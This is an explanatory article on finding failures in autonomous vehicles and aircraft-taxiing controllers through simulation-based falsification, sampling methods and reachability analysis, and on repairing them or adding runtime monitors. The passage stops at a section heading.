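# Combining Failure Search with Controller Repair or Runtime Guarding in Autonomous Systems

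## What counts as a failure, and what can be done once one is found?

Self-driving cars, drones, mobile robots and some experimental aircraft run on software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering and braking commands. Before such a machine operates among people, its engineers search for situations in which it fails, mostly in simulation, where a crash does no damage. They can then use the failures to repair the software or to build a runtime guard, an added component that detects trouble during operation and hands control to something safer. They often search again afterwards, because the changed system may fail in new situations.

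Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give two reasons for relying on simulation. Real-world tests can be too dangerous during development, and proving mathematically that a system is safe under every condition often does not scale to systems this complex. Search gives a weaker result than proof because it can find failures but cannot show that none exist, although confidence does grow with the number of passing runs.

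### The controller and its surroundings

The controller is the program or neural network that turns observations into commands, which machine-learning researchers often call a policy. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses automatic emergency braking as its example. A camera and an image classifier detect an obstacle, and the controller sets the brakes and the acceleration from the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. Braking then changes where the car is when the camera takes its next picture. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller and its surroundings keep affecting each other.

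Testers search such a loop by varying environment parameters, such as the weather, the time of day, the starting position or the behaviour of other vehicles, and have the simulator render the images. They cannot search image by image, because a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 values, and nearly all of them are noise that no camera would record.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software toolkit for this kind of testing, shows why the choice is useful. A simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. The testers allowed small changes to the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the test car's cruising speed and reaction time. The search found a crash in which the vehicle behind the cones was orange and the neural network failed to detect the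 cones, so the car began its lane change too late and hit the vehicle. A run like this, or the set of conditions that produces it, is called a counterexample, and automated search for counterexamples is called falsification. Because the testers had varied colours and positions, the counterexample was described in terms that an engineer can understand and act on.

Much of the evidence on repairs and guards comes from TaxiNet, an experimental prototype that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway but never meant to deploy. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A short handwritten rule then uses these estimates to steer.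 In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) tested a version on a simulated Cessna moving at 5 m/s. Its rule is u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44h), where p is the estimated cross-track error, h the estimated heading error and u the rate of turn. The minus signs make the aircraft turn back towards the line. Both estimates matter because an aircraft to one side of the line needs less correction if it already points back towards it than if it points away. Researchers still use the taxiing task as a test case, for instance in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a study of runtime protection.

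### Writing down what must not happen

A search needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the whole system must do or avoid. A failure is any violation of the specification. Researchers usually write specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language whose operators include "always" and "eventually". Corso and colleagues give the example that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Another example requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

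Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) expressed this as two formulas. The first, for runs that start close to the centreline, requires that the cross-track error never exceed 1.5 m. In many of their tests, however, they let the aircraft start up to 8 m from the centreline, and any start more than 1.5 m away would violate the first formula immediately, whatever the controller did. The second formula therefore requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds.

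Chakraborty and Bansal use a looser definition of failure, in which TaxiNet fails when the aircraft is 10 m or more from the centreline, which on their runway means that it has left the pavement. An aircraft that strays 3 m and keeps taxiing therefore violates Boeing's requirement but not theirs. Of more than 4,000 random runs by Fremont and colleagues, 45% violated the second 1.5 m formula, while in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway, so the choice of definition changes the failure count about fivefold. Failure rates from different TaxiNet studies can be compared only after checking which failure each study counted. Specifications can also be incomplete, since both the 1.5 m rule and the runway rule would accept an aircraft that sat still on the centreline.

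### The robustness value

A pass or fail result gives a search little guidance on where to look next. Most tools therefore compute a robustness value, which is positive when a run satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it. The size of the value measures by how much. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out the usual scheme, in which zero is inconclusive. The calculation starts from a margin at each moment, which for the 1.5 m rule is 1.5 minus the size of the cross-track error. "Always" takes the minimum margin over time, since one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum, since one good moment satisfies it.

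Suppose that a very short run has four recorded errors: 0.4, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.2 m.

| Sample | Error (m) | Margin (m) | Lowest margin from here to the end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under "always within 1.5 m", the value is the smallest margin, 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the run fails by 30 cm. The second formula combines the two rules by requiring the aircraft to eventually come within 1.5 m and stay there. Its value is the largest entry in the last column, 0.3, so the same run passes if the fourth sample falls within the first 10 seconds. A pass that depends on one final sample is weak evidence that the aircraft will stay within 1.5 m, but in the 30-second simulations it had to do so for at least 20 seconds after the deadline.

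The value can guide a search. Conditions that produce a value of 0.1 are a better place to look for a failure than conditions that produce 1.1, and many search algorithms work by pushing the value down until it turns negative. But the value is a crude summary. Because it is a minimum, a run that strays 1.8 m from the line once scores the same as a run that stays 1.8 m away throughout. Corso and colleagues also note that when a specification combines several quantities, those with larger numerical magnitudes can dominate the result, so distances in metres may outweigh angles in fractions of a degree unless the tester rescales them.

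### Wrong estimates and failed runs

All these definitions apply to the whole system. Testing the neural network alone, by comparing its estimates with the truth and counting every large error as a failure, flags errors that don't make the system fail and misses system failures that occur without a large error.

Many perception errors are harmless. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, observe that standard scores penalise a detector equally for missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane and for missing a car 10 m straight ahead on a collision course. Using two public driving datasets, they calculated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error, though the share depends on those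 thresholds. The calculation also uses recorded drives, where the car's actions cannot change what happens next, and they say it does not replace closed-loop testing.

Small errors, however, can accumulate. In one of the recordings, the tracking software spent 19 seconds reporting a vehicle that did not exist. The braking needed to avoid it never exceeded 1.6 m/s², which is moderate, but over the whole episode it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h.

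*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) compares two sets of starting states for TaxiNet: those where the network's estimation error exceeded a threshold, and those from which the simulated aircraft left the runway. The two sets did not match. The aircraft taxied safely from one state with a large estimation error, probably because the steering rule coped with the errors along the way, but ran off the runway from another where the error was below the threshold. Changing the threshold changed where the sets differed but did not make them match. This can happen in a closed loop because each estimate affects the steering, which changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next image, on which the network may do better or worse.

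A system can fail even without a perception error. Chakraborty and Bansal replaced the network with perfect knowledge of the aircraft's position and still found starting states, close to the runway's edge, from which the aircraft could not turn in time and left the pavement. Improving the network would not remove those failures. Fremont and colleagues also replaced the network's estimates with true positions, but in their tests the aircraft then satisfied the 10-second formula in every counterexample they retested, so the network had caused all of those failures. The two findings are compatible because Fremont and colleagues had limited the starting positions and angles to those from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time.

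Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia turned this kind of substitution into a general method. They analyse the system once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Failures that occur even with the perfect classifier point to the controller or to physics. Where the system passes with both, they set the classifier's mistakes aside. A closer look at the real classifier is worth the computing time in the remaining conditions, where the system passes with correct classification but fails with incorrect classification. The method also avoids the need to formally define what it means to recognise a car correctly in every possible picture, a problem with no good solution, and relies instead on requirements that are much easier to write down, such as "keep at least 5 m from the obstacle".

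### From a failure to a remedy

After finding counterexamples, engineers diagnose them by sorting them into failure modes, which are groups of failures that share a cause. Fremont and colleagues did this for TaxiNet. Boeing had given the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance where its gaps were. Under a clear sky, the network tracked the line badly at two or three in the afternoon, even though the runway was bright and it did very well at noon. Images from different hours showed the aircraft's own shadow entering the picture shortly after noon and moving across it. To test whether the shadow was the cause, the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator and repeated the runs, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

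Once engineers know the cause, they have two kinds of remedy. A repair changes the controller or the design before or between deployments, for example by retraining the network on images with shadows or by rewriting the steering rule. The new version runs all the time, including in situations that the old one handled well, and a new failure in one of those situations is called a regression.

A runtime guard leaves the controller unchanged and adds a monitor that predicts or detects failures during operation. The system's behavior changes only when the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback controller or a correction. The guard therefore helps only with failures that the monitor catches early enough and that the fallback or correction can handle.

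*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, those that reject inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for abnormal behaviour in the model itself. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal instead trained their monitor on failures found by their search. On TaxiNet, they tried retraining the network and, separately, pairing the monitor with fallbacks that switched to a noisy satellite position or slowed the aircraft down.

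The search has to start again after either remedy, because the old counterexamples were found before the system changed. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a refined controller may have failure modes that the original lacked. Fremont and colleagues saw something similar when they trained one version of TaxiNet with extra images from around a runway intersection. It did better there but worse along the rest of the runway than two other retrained versions. Adding a guard also requires a new search, since an alarm at the wrong moment can take the aircraft into positions and speeds that no earlier test covered. Fremont and colleagues searched, diagnosed and retrained only once, and listed repeating the sequence among their future work.

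## How is a simulator searched for failures?

A search treats the simulator as a function. The input is a list of numbers, x, that sets the environment parameters for one run. The output is the robustness value ρ(x), which the search tries to reduce below zero. Most search algorithms need only these inputs and outputs, so they work the same way whether the controller is a handwritten steering rule or a neural network.

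The list of numbers that defines a simulated run can be short or very long. A starting position, a heading and a time of day make three numbers, but disturbing the sensors throughout a run takes far more. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) altered six readings of an F-16 autopilot at each of 200 time steps, which makes 1,200 numbers.

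Each evaluation also requires a simulation run. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full run of a simulated drone took over 24 seconds, so 1,500 runs would take ten hours. A surrogate, a simplified model that keeps only the behaviour relevant to one requirement, took less than half a second per run. Search algorithms differ mainly in how they choose which simulation to run next.

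### Three aims

In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define falsification as the search for any failure, meaning any x with ρ(x) < 0.

A search can also aim to find the most likely failure. This requires a probability density p(x), built from data or expert judgement, that describes how often each set of conditions occurs. The search maximises p(x) among all x with ρ(x) < 0.

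A tester may also want to sample the whole range of failures in proportion to how often they would happen. The target is then the distribution p(x | failure), which is zero where the system passes and proportional to p(x) where it fails. Corso and colleagues discuss the closely related task of estimating the total probability of failure.

Searches with these three aims can return different failures for the same car. Suppose the car fails in thick fog, which is fairly common, and when a lorry ahead sheds its load, which is very rare. A falsifier may return either failure, while a search for the most likely failure should return the one in fog. Sampling would return many varied failures in fog and occasionally one in which a lorry sheds its load.

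### Choosing what to vary

The parameters that a search varies limit what engineers can learn from a counterexample. Suppose a search changes 300 scattered pixels in a runway image and the steering network then misjudges the aircraft's position. The network is evidently fragile, but engineers can't tell from the image which other images would cause the same error. The pixels would also have to change again in every later frame, because the aircraft moves. A failure at "clear sky, 15:00" is much more useful because engineers can rerun the simulation at 14:45 or under cloud, and can collect more training images from that hour. Fremont and colleagues found the shadow that confused TaxiNet by varying the time of day.

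Long sequences of sensor noise have a similar drawback. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, notes that they give examples of failure without a high-level description, and proposes searching for the description itself. It uses a genetic algorithm to evolve temporal-logic formulas about the disturbances until the disturbances that satisfy a formula produce failures. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts from named environment variables and also records the type of each failure, such as which obstacle a car hit on an obstructed track. Its aim is to reproduce the failure under similar conditions and then find a minimal change that avoids it.

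Scenic, a programming language developed at the University of California, Berkeley, lets testers describe a family of such situations. A Scenic program lists the objects in a scene, places them relative to one another, and gives a range or probability distribution for everything uncertain. For the taxiing task, a program could place the aircraft within 8 m of the centreline, turn it by up to 30 degrees, choose a time between 6:00 and 18:00, and allow rain only under cloud. Scenic draws a concrete scene from this description, discards it if it breaks one of the program's requirements, and otherwise passes it to the simulator. Testers can also let a search algorithm choose the values of some parameters instead of drawing them at random. Fremont and colleagues used Scenic in this way for TaxiNet, together with the VERIFAI toolkit.

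A search over meaningful parameters, however, can only find failures caused by things those parameters describe. If no parameter describes skid marks on the runway, the search will never find a failure that skid marks cause.

### Random and evenly spaced runs

The simplest method draws each x at random from p(x). It needs no tuning, and the failures it finds are a fair sample of all failures, but it is slow when failures are rare. Delecki and colleagues used it to collect a reference set of 1,000 failures for a simulated lunar lander that failed about once in 1.8 million runs. They needed two billion runs, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

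Random points also clump and leave gaps. A Halton sequence avoids this by repeatedly dividing the range. For one parameter, the sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. On a day from 6:00 to 18:00, these fractions correspond to 12:00, 9:00, 15:00, 7:30, 13:30, 10:30 and 16:30, so after seven runs every time in that range is within an hour and a half of a test. A second parameter uses thirds and ninths instead of halves and quarters, which keeps the two from rising and falling together. Unlike a grid, the sequence doesn't require testers to fix the number of runs in advance.

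Testing evenly spaced points is a good way to start with three or four parameters, but it is infeasible for the F-16's 1,200 parameters, because even two values for each would make 2^1,200 combinations.

### Using earlier runs to choose the next

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators with few parameters. After a few initial runs, the algorithm fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts ρ at every untested x and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then selects the next x to test, often the one with the lowest μ − 2σ, where μ is the predicted robustness and σ its standard deviation. If the model predicts 0.5 ± 0.1 at noon and 0.8 ± 0.6 at 17:00, the scores are 0.3 and −0.4, so the algorithm tests 17:00, where the predicted robustness is higher but much less certain. It then updates the model with the result and repeats the process.

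The cross-entropy method draws a batch of runs from a probability distribution over x, refits the distribution to the runs with the lowest robustness values, and repeats. In an invented example, the only parameter is the time of day, and the taxiing system fails between 14:00 and 16:00. The search has no information about this window and starts from a normal distribution with a mean of 11:00 and a standard deviation of 3 hours. In each round, it draws six runs and keeps the three with the lowest robustness values.

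| Round | Time and robustness value of each run | Runs kept | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:00 (3.5), 9:00 (2.5), 10:00 (2.0), 12:00 (1.0), 13:00 (0.5), 17:00 (0.5) | 12:00, 13:00, 17:00 | 14:00 | 2.2 h |
| 2 | 10:30 (1.75), 12:30 (0.75), 13:30 (0.25), 14:30 (−0.25), 15:30 (−0.25), 17:00 (0.5) | 13:30, 14:30, 15:30 | 14:30 | 0.8 h |

The search finds no failures in round 1, but the better runs from that round shift the distribution towards the afternoon, and the search finds two failures in round 2. The share of the distribution between 14:00 and 16:00 rises from 11% at the start to 32% after round 1 and 70% after round 2.

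Suppose the system also fails from 8:00 to 8:20, when the sun is low. The runs at 7:00 and 9:00 miss this window, and by the end of round 2 the distribution has almost no weight left in the morning. More rounds would narrow the distribution further. Researchers call it mode collapse when the search settles on one group of failures and stops producing the others. Starting with several bell curves instead of one makes mode collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

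### An adversary that acts during the run

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement-learning agent to choose disturbances while the simulation runs. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, it selects a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a gust of wind, and the simulator advances and reports whether the system has failed. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which describes the method for use on ships, credits Lee and colleagues with a notable early use. They searched for the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision despite a prototype collision-avoidance system.

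The reward depends on both whether a run ends in failure and how likely its errors are. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a truck by adding errors to its estimate of another vehicle's position. At every step, the agent received log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the error a it had just added. Only runs without a collision brought a further penalty, equal to a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the smallest distance between the vehicles. Near misses therefore scored better than wide ones even before the first collision.

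Because of the logarithm, the reward is higher for small, persistent errors than for a single large error that produces the same displacement. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of z standard deviations lowers the reward by z²/2. A single error of three standard deviations therefore lowers it by 4.5, while three errors of one standard deviation lower it by 1.5 in total.

The balance between finding failures and finding likely ones depends on tuning. When Warner and colleagues raised the fixed penalty from 500 to 10,000 in preliminary trials, the share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 45% to 96%, but the errors that caused the collisions became much less likely. Corso and colleagues say the method works well for long runs and environments with their own randomness, but that training can need many simulations and break down easily.

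### Gradients and Markov chains

Some simulators are differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how ρ would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. A search can then move all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers ρ, run the simulation again and repeat. One calculation covers every parameter, whereas testing them one by one would take an extra run for each. This saves many runs in a problem like the drone swarm in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), where 1,280 numbers describe the wind.

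Gradient descent has two drawbacks. Many simulators are not differentiable, and sudden events such as collisions make gradients unreliable even in those that are. The search also settles in the nearest local minimum, so it typically returns a single counterexample.

Dawson and Fan therefore replaced minimisation with sampling by a Markov chain, a sequence in which each point depends only on the one before it. Each x has a weight, which is p(x) multiplied by the exponential of a cost that is higher for worse runs. From the current x, the algorithm proposes a small random change and runs the simulation. It accepts the change if the weight rises. If the weight falls to 30% of its previous value, for example, it accepts the change with 30% probability. Occasionally accepting a safer run lets the chain leave one group of bad runs and reach another. Over many steps, the chain visits conditions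 in proportion to their weight. A gradient-based version shifts each proposal along the slope before adding the random part, and adjusts the acceptance rule to account for the shift.

In theory, this scales well. Dawson and Fan prove that the number of steps needed in each round grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, provided that the cost function is smooth and p(x) falls off fast enough to outweigh it at the extremes. In practice, a chain may take very long to cross from one group of failures to another if a wide range of safe conditions lies between them. Dawson and Fan ran many chains from different starting points, with the option of phasing in the cost function gradually.

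### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise step by step, and is best known for generating images. In Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling, Delecki and colleagues trained one to generate disturbances:

1. Draw disturbances from p(x), simulate them and record their robustness values.
2. Set a threshold that the lowest 30% or 50% of the values fall below, and train the model on the runs under it. The model receives the robustness value along with each disturbance, so that it can later generate disturbances for a requested value.
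3. Request values between the current threshold and failure, simulate the disturbances that the model generates, and add the results to the data.
4. Lower the threshold and train again, until the threshold reaches the level that counts as failure.

The cross-entropy method tightens its threshold in a similar way but fits simple bell curves, whereas a diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures with complicated shapes.

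Delecki and colleagues compared the two methods and adaptive stress testing on five problems, giving each the same number of simulations. They measured how many of the generated disturbances caused a failure, and coverage, the share of failures in the random reference set that had a generated failure close by.

| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 0.876 |
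| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.031 |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 0.981 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.341 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures most reliably, but those failures covered only 3% of the reference set. Part of the gap arose because the method missed one of the lander's two groups of failures. The researchers found no separate groups on the F-16, so the adversary's failures there must have been concentrated in a tiny part of a single group. The method aims for the most likely failure rather than for coverage, which makes this result less surprising. The cross-entropy results on the F-16 varied so much between repetitions that the average of 0.341 is only a rough guide.

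Later driving tests found a similar pattern. In one scenario of *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method produced too few failures from two regions and too many from a third that was rare. The diffusion model followed the true distribution more closely, although at most 21% of its samples led to a collision. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a related method, which reweights the sampling distribution exponentially towards failure, and proves that the probability of drawing a failure approaches one as the strength of the reweighting grows without limit.

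These were all research problems with fairly simple controllers. Warner and colleagues tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of it on a motorway. Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs. A standard academic driver model, by comparison, crashed in 40% of random runs, so we can learn little from such models about how hard it is to find failures in a commercial product.

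After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and diffusion sampling in 3.1%, or nine runs. Each collision cost about 2 cents of computing with adaptive stress testing and 52 cents with diffusion sampling. Although adaptive stress testing's reward favoured likely sensor errors, the errors behind diffusion sampling's collisions were much more likely, about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. Diffusion sampling's collisions were also more varied, while adaptive stress testing kept producing much the same pattern. Nine collisions in one scenario are weak evidence of variety, but the ranking agrees with the results of Delecki and colleagues.

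### How the tools compare

The broadest regular comparison of falsifiers is ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that test and verify systems combining software with physical processes. The benchmarks include an automatic gearbox, a convoy of five cars and a pacemaker. Each team runs its own tool ten times per requirement, normally with a limit of 1,500 simulations, and the organisers recheck many of the reported counterexamples. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with seven tools and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, with eight, but neither report names a winner.

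The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded, with the average number of simulations in those successful runs in brackets. In the gearbox test, a car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. The two convoy rules concern the gaps between cars.

| Method (tool, year) | Gearbox, speed limit | Convoy, rule CC4 | Convoy, rule CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 0 | 10 (37) |
| Surrogate model (FReaK, 2025) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (1,350) | 10 (48) |
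| Gaussian processes (Part-X, 2025) | 10 (31) | 0 | 10 (30) |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal, 2026) | 10 (31) | 8 (44) | 10 (4.5) |
| Language model (GLLMPro, 2026) | 10 (1) | not reported | 7 (251) |

Random sampling found no violations of the speed limit, but with the same input format it violated the other nine gearbox requirements in every run. The speed limit is harder because very few inputs violate it. Part-X estimated, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.06% of the possible inputs do. At that rate, even 1,500 random inputs would produce less than one violation on average. Beating random sampling only on easy requirements is therefore very weak evidence that a search tool works well.

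GLLMPro prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs, giving it the requirement, the signal names and the results so far. Its first input broke the speed limit in every run, presumably because GPT-5 had learned from text about cars that full throttle and no brake produce a high speed. On convoy rule CC5, where the answer is less obvious, it found no violation in three of ten runs, while random sampling always found one. The model dates from August 2025 and ran with little reasoning effort, so newer models may well do better.

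CRLFal did well on both convoy rules with only 100 simulations allowed. Its agent receives a reward at every step based on how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation, so it does not have to wait for the robustness value of the finished run.

Comparisons between the teams are still rough because they used different computers, some tuned their tools for each requirement, and one wrote search hints by hand after studying the models. For a steam condenser, the outcome also depended on which tools entered. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten runs with freely chosen inputs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and none of the tools that tried the condenser that year found one, so an engineer with only those tools could easily have concluded that the condenser was safe.

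### Why the worst case is a poor basis for repair

ARCH-COMP counts a run as a success once it finds one counterexample. One counterexample is enough to show that a system needs work, but engineers need a varied set of failures to repair it. Searching for the lowest possible robustness value tends not to produce such a set.

The worst case may be impossible to repair. Minimising ρ favours situations that no controller could survive, such as a vehicle cutting in a few metres ahead of a loaded truck. Warner and colleagues found nine collisions using diffusion sampling. Avoiding four of them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which was more than the truck could manage. The other five were planner failures, which engineers can address. The worst case may also be so improbable that repairing it does little for road safety.

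Repeating the search may not help, because an optimiser that starts again often finds nearly the same failure. A thousand near-copies of one failure give retraining little more information than the first, and they can mislead it. When Warner and colleagues condensed 300 of the adversary's collisions into three typical error patterns, they found that the adversary first shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the right, although only a shift to the left was needed to cause the crash. A controller retrained on those runs could learn to react to the harmless rightward shift.

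Dawson and Fan draw a sample of likely and severe failures, rather than using only the worst case, and judge each candidate design by its average performance over the sample. Suppose that a change to a drone swarm's flight plan removes one failure in an east wind but causes two in a west wind. The change looks like an improvement when tested only against the worst case, the east wind, but not when tested against a sample that includes both winds.

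## Can failures be computed instead of found by test runs?

A simulated run shows whether one starting point leads to failure. Reachability analysis covers all starting points at once by computing which states of a system lead to failure under a given controller within a set time. For TaxiNet, a state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway and its heading.

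### The tube and the value function

The calculation starts from the failure set, the states that are themselves failures, such as every position 10 m or more from the centreline. A function l(x) gives the signed distance from a state x to this set. It is positive outside the set, zero at its edge and negative inside, so an aircraft 7 m from the centreline has l = 3 m. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value of l along the system's path from state x at time t to the end time T. In the terms used earlier, V is the robustness value of the rule "always stay out of the failure set", except that zero now counts as a failure. The backward reachable tube is the set of states where V(x, t) ≤ 0.

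Suppose a robot should follow a line on a track that ends 5 m to the right of the line, so l(x) = 5 − x. The controller moves the robot by 1 m each second. From 1 or 2 m it steers back to the line, but from 3 or 4 m it mistakes the marking at the track's edge for the line and steers towards it. A robot at 5 m has failed and stays there.

| Position (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
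| Position one second later | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| V with no time left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| V with 1 s left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V with 2 s left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no time left, V equals l. In each later row, V is the smaller of l at the robot's current position and the previous row's value at its next position. At 3 m with 2 s left, l is 2, but the robot moves to 4 m, where V with 1 s left is 0, so V is also 0 at 3 m. The tube therefore grows from 5 m to include 4 m and then 3 m. It stops growing there because a robot at 2 m never reaches 3 m.

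This calculation requires six queries to the controller, one for each position, however far ahead it extends. Separate ten-second runs from all six positions would require 60 queries, most of them repeats.

A real vehicle moves continuously, so the row-by-row rule becomes a differential equation, which gives the method its full name, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

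Here f(x) is the rate at which the state changes under the controller, and ∇V is the slope of V in each dimension of the state. At least one of the two terms must be zero. If l(x) − V is zero, the system is already as close to failure as it will get. Otherwise the system will get closer later, and V stays constant until it reaches its closest point.

### Replacing the camera with samples

Solving the equation requires knowing f(x), and therefore the controller's command, at every state. This is hard when the controller uses a camera, because the command depends on the image, and nobody has a formula for the image a wing camera records at a given position and time of day.

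Chakraborty and Bansal avoided this problem by noting that numerical solvers need only the command at each point of a grid, not a formula. They placed a virtual camera at 101 × 101 × 101 states in the flight simulator X-Plane, passed each image to TaxiNet and recorded the resulting rate of turn. The solver then computed the failures from these recorded values, without any more images.

Such a grid covers one runway in one set of conditions. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, had to compute 12 separate tubes to cover three runways, two times of day and two kinds of sky. Treating the conditions as extra dimensions soon takes too much computation, because a grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points in three dimensions and ten billion in five. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained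 Model Predictive Control* (2026) says grids are usually practical only in fewer than six dimensions.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate V. Its inputs are the state, the time of day, the cloud cover and the time remaining. They queried the simulator at about a million sampled combinations of state and conditions, and trained the network with DeepReach, a method Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021. At each sample, DeepReach calculates how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation and adjusts the network to reduce the discrepancy, so training doesn't require correct values of V. The states and conditions for which the trained network gives V ≤ 0 form what the researchers call a neural reachable tube.

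Each of the five runways has its own network, because training a single network on all of them was unstable. The tubes cover only the next 10 seconds, so an aircraft that would leave the runway after 12 seconds counts as safe.

### What the tubes revealed about TaxiNet

Engineers can compare the tubes for two sets of conditions and look for states that belong to only one. On a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, some starting states to the right of the centreline, 110 m along, were in the morning tube but not in the night one. This was surprising because cameras usually do worse in the dark. When the researchers simulated a run from one of these states, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the pavement. At night the marking was too dark to mislead the network, and the aircraft taxied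 safely.

Chakraborty and Bansal had already tested this explanation in two ways. They covered the marking with a patch the colour of the runway, and the aircraft then completed the morning run. They also pasted the marking from the morning image into the night image at different strengths, and the error in the estimated position grew as the marking became brighter. The second test is more convincing because it changed only the marking.

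At 190 m along the runway, the difference was reversed, and some states near the left edge were only in the night tube because the network could not detect the centreline in the dark. The tubes were also larger on the right of the runway than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway when the aircraft is on the right. Cloud made little difference, probably because TaxiNet averages neighbouring pixels before it processes the image.

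The aircraft's evening shadow made little difference either, although it had misled the version of TaxiNet that Fremont and colleagues tested. A list of one trained network's failure modes therefore does not carry over to another network for the same task.

The tube shows where the failures are but not what causes them. To find the cause, people still had to compare the tubes, choose states to simulate and look at the images. Even without a diagnosis, the labels can be used to train a runtime monitor.

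### What the computation cost

Chakraborty and colleagues took about 15 hours to compute a neural tube. Training took two of those hours, and rendering images and running TaxiNet on them took most of the rest. The team estimated that the same job would take 19 hours with a grid and about 70 days with a million separate 6-second runs.

The saving over the grid was small because the two added conditions had only three and two possible values. It should grow if engineers add conditions that vary continuously, such as the height of the sun.

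The 70 days is the time needed to simulate a run from every sampled state, which none of the search methods in the previous section tries to do. Chakraborty and Bansal needed 145 random runs on average to find the side-marking failure once, or about a quarter of an hour at 6 seconds a run. Search is therefore much faster for finding a single example of this failure. Spending 15 hours to compute the tube is worthwhile when engineers want to know how far the failure extends or in which conditions it disappears.

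### Learned tubes can miss failures

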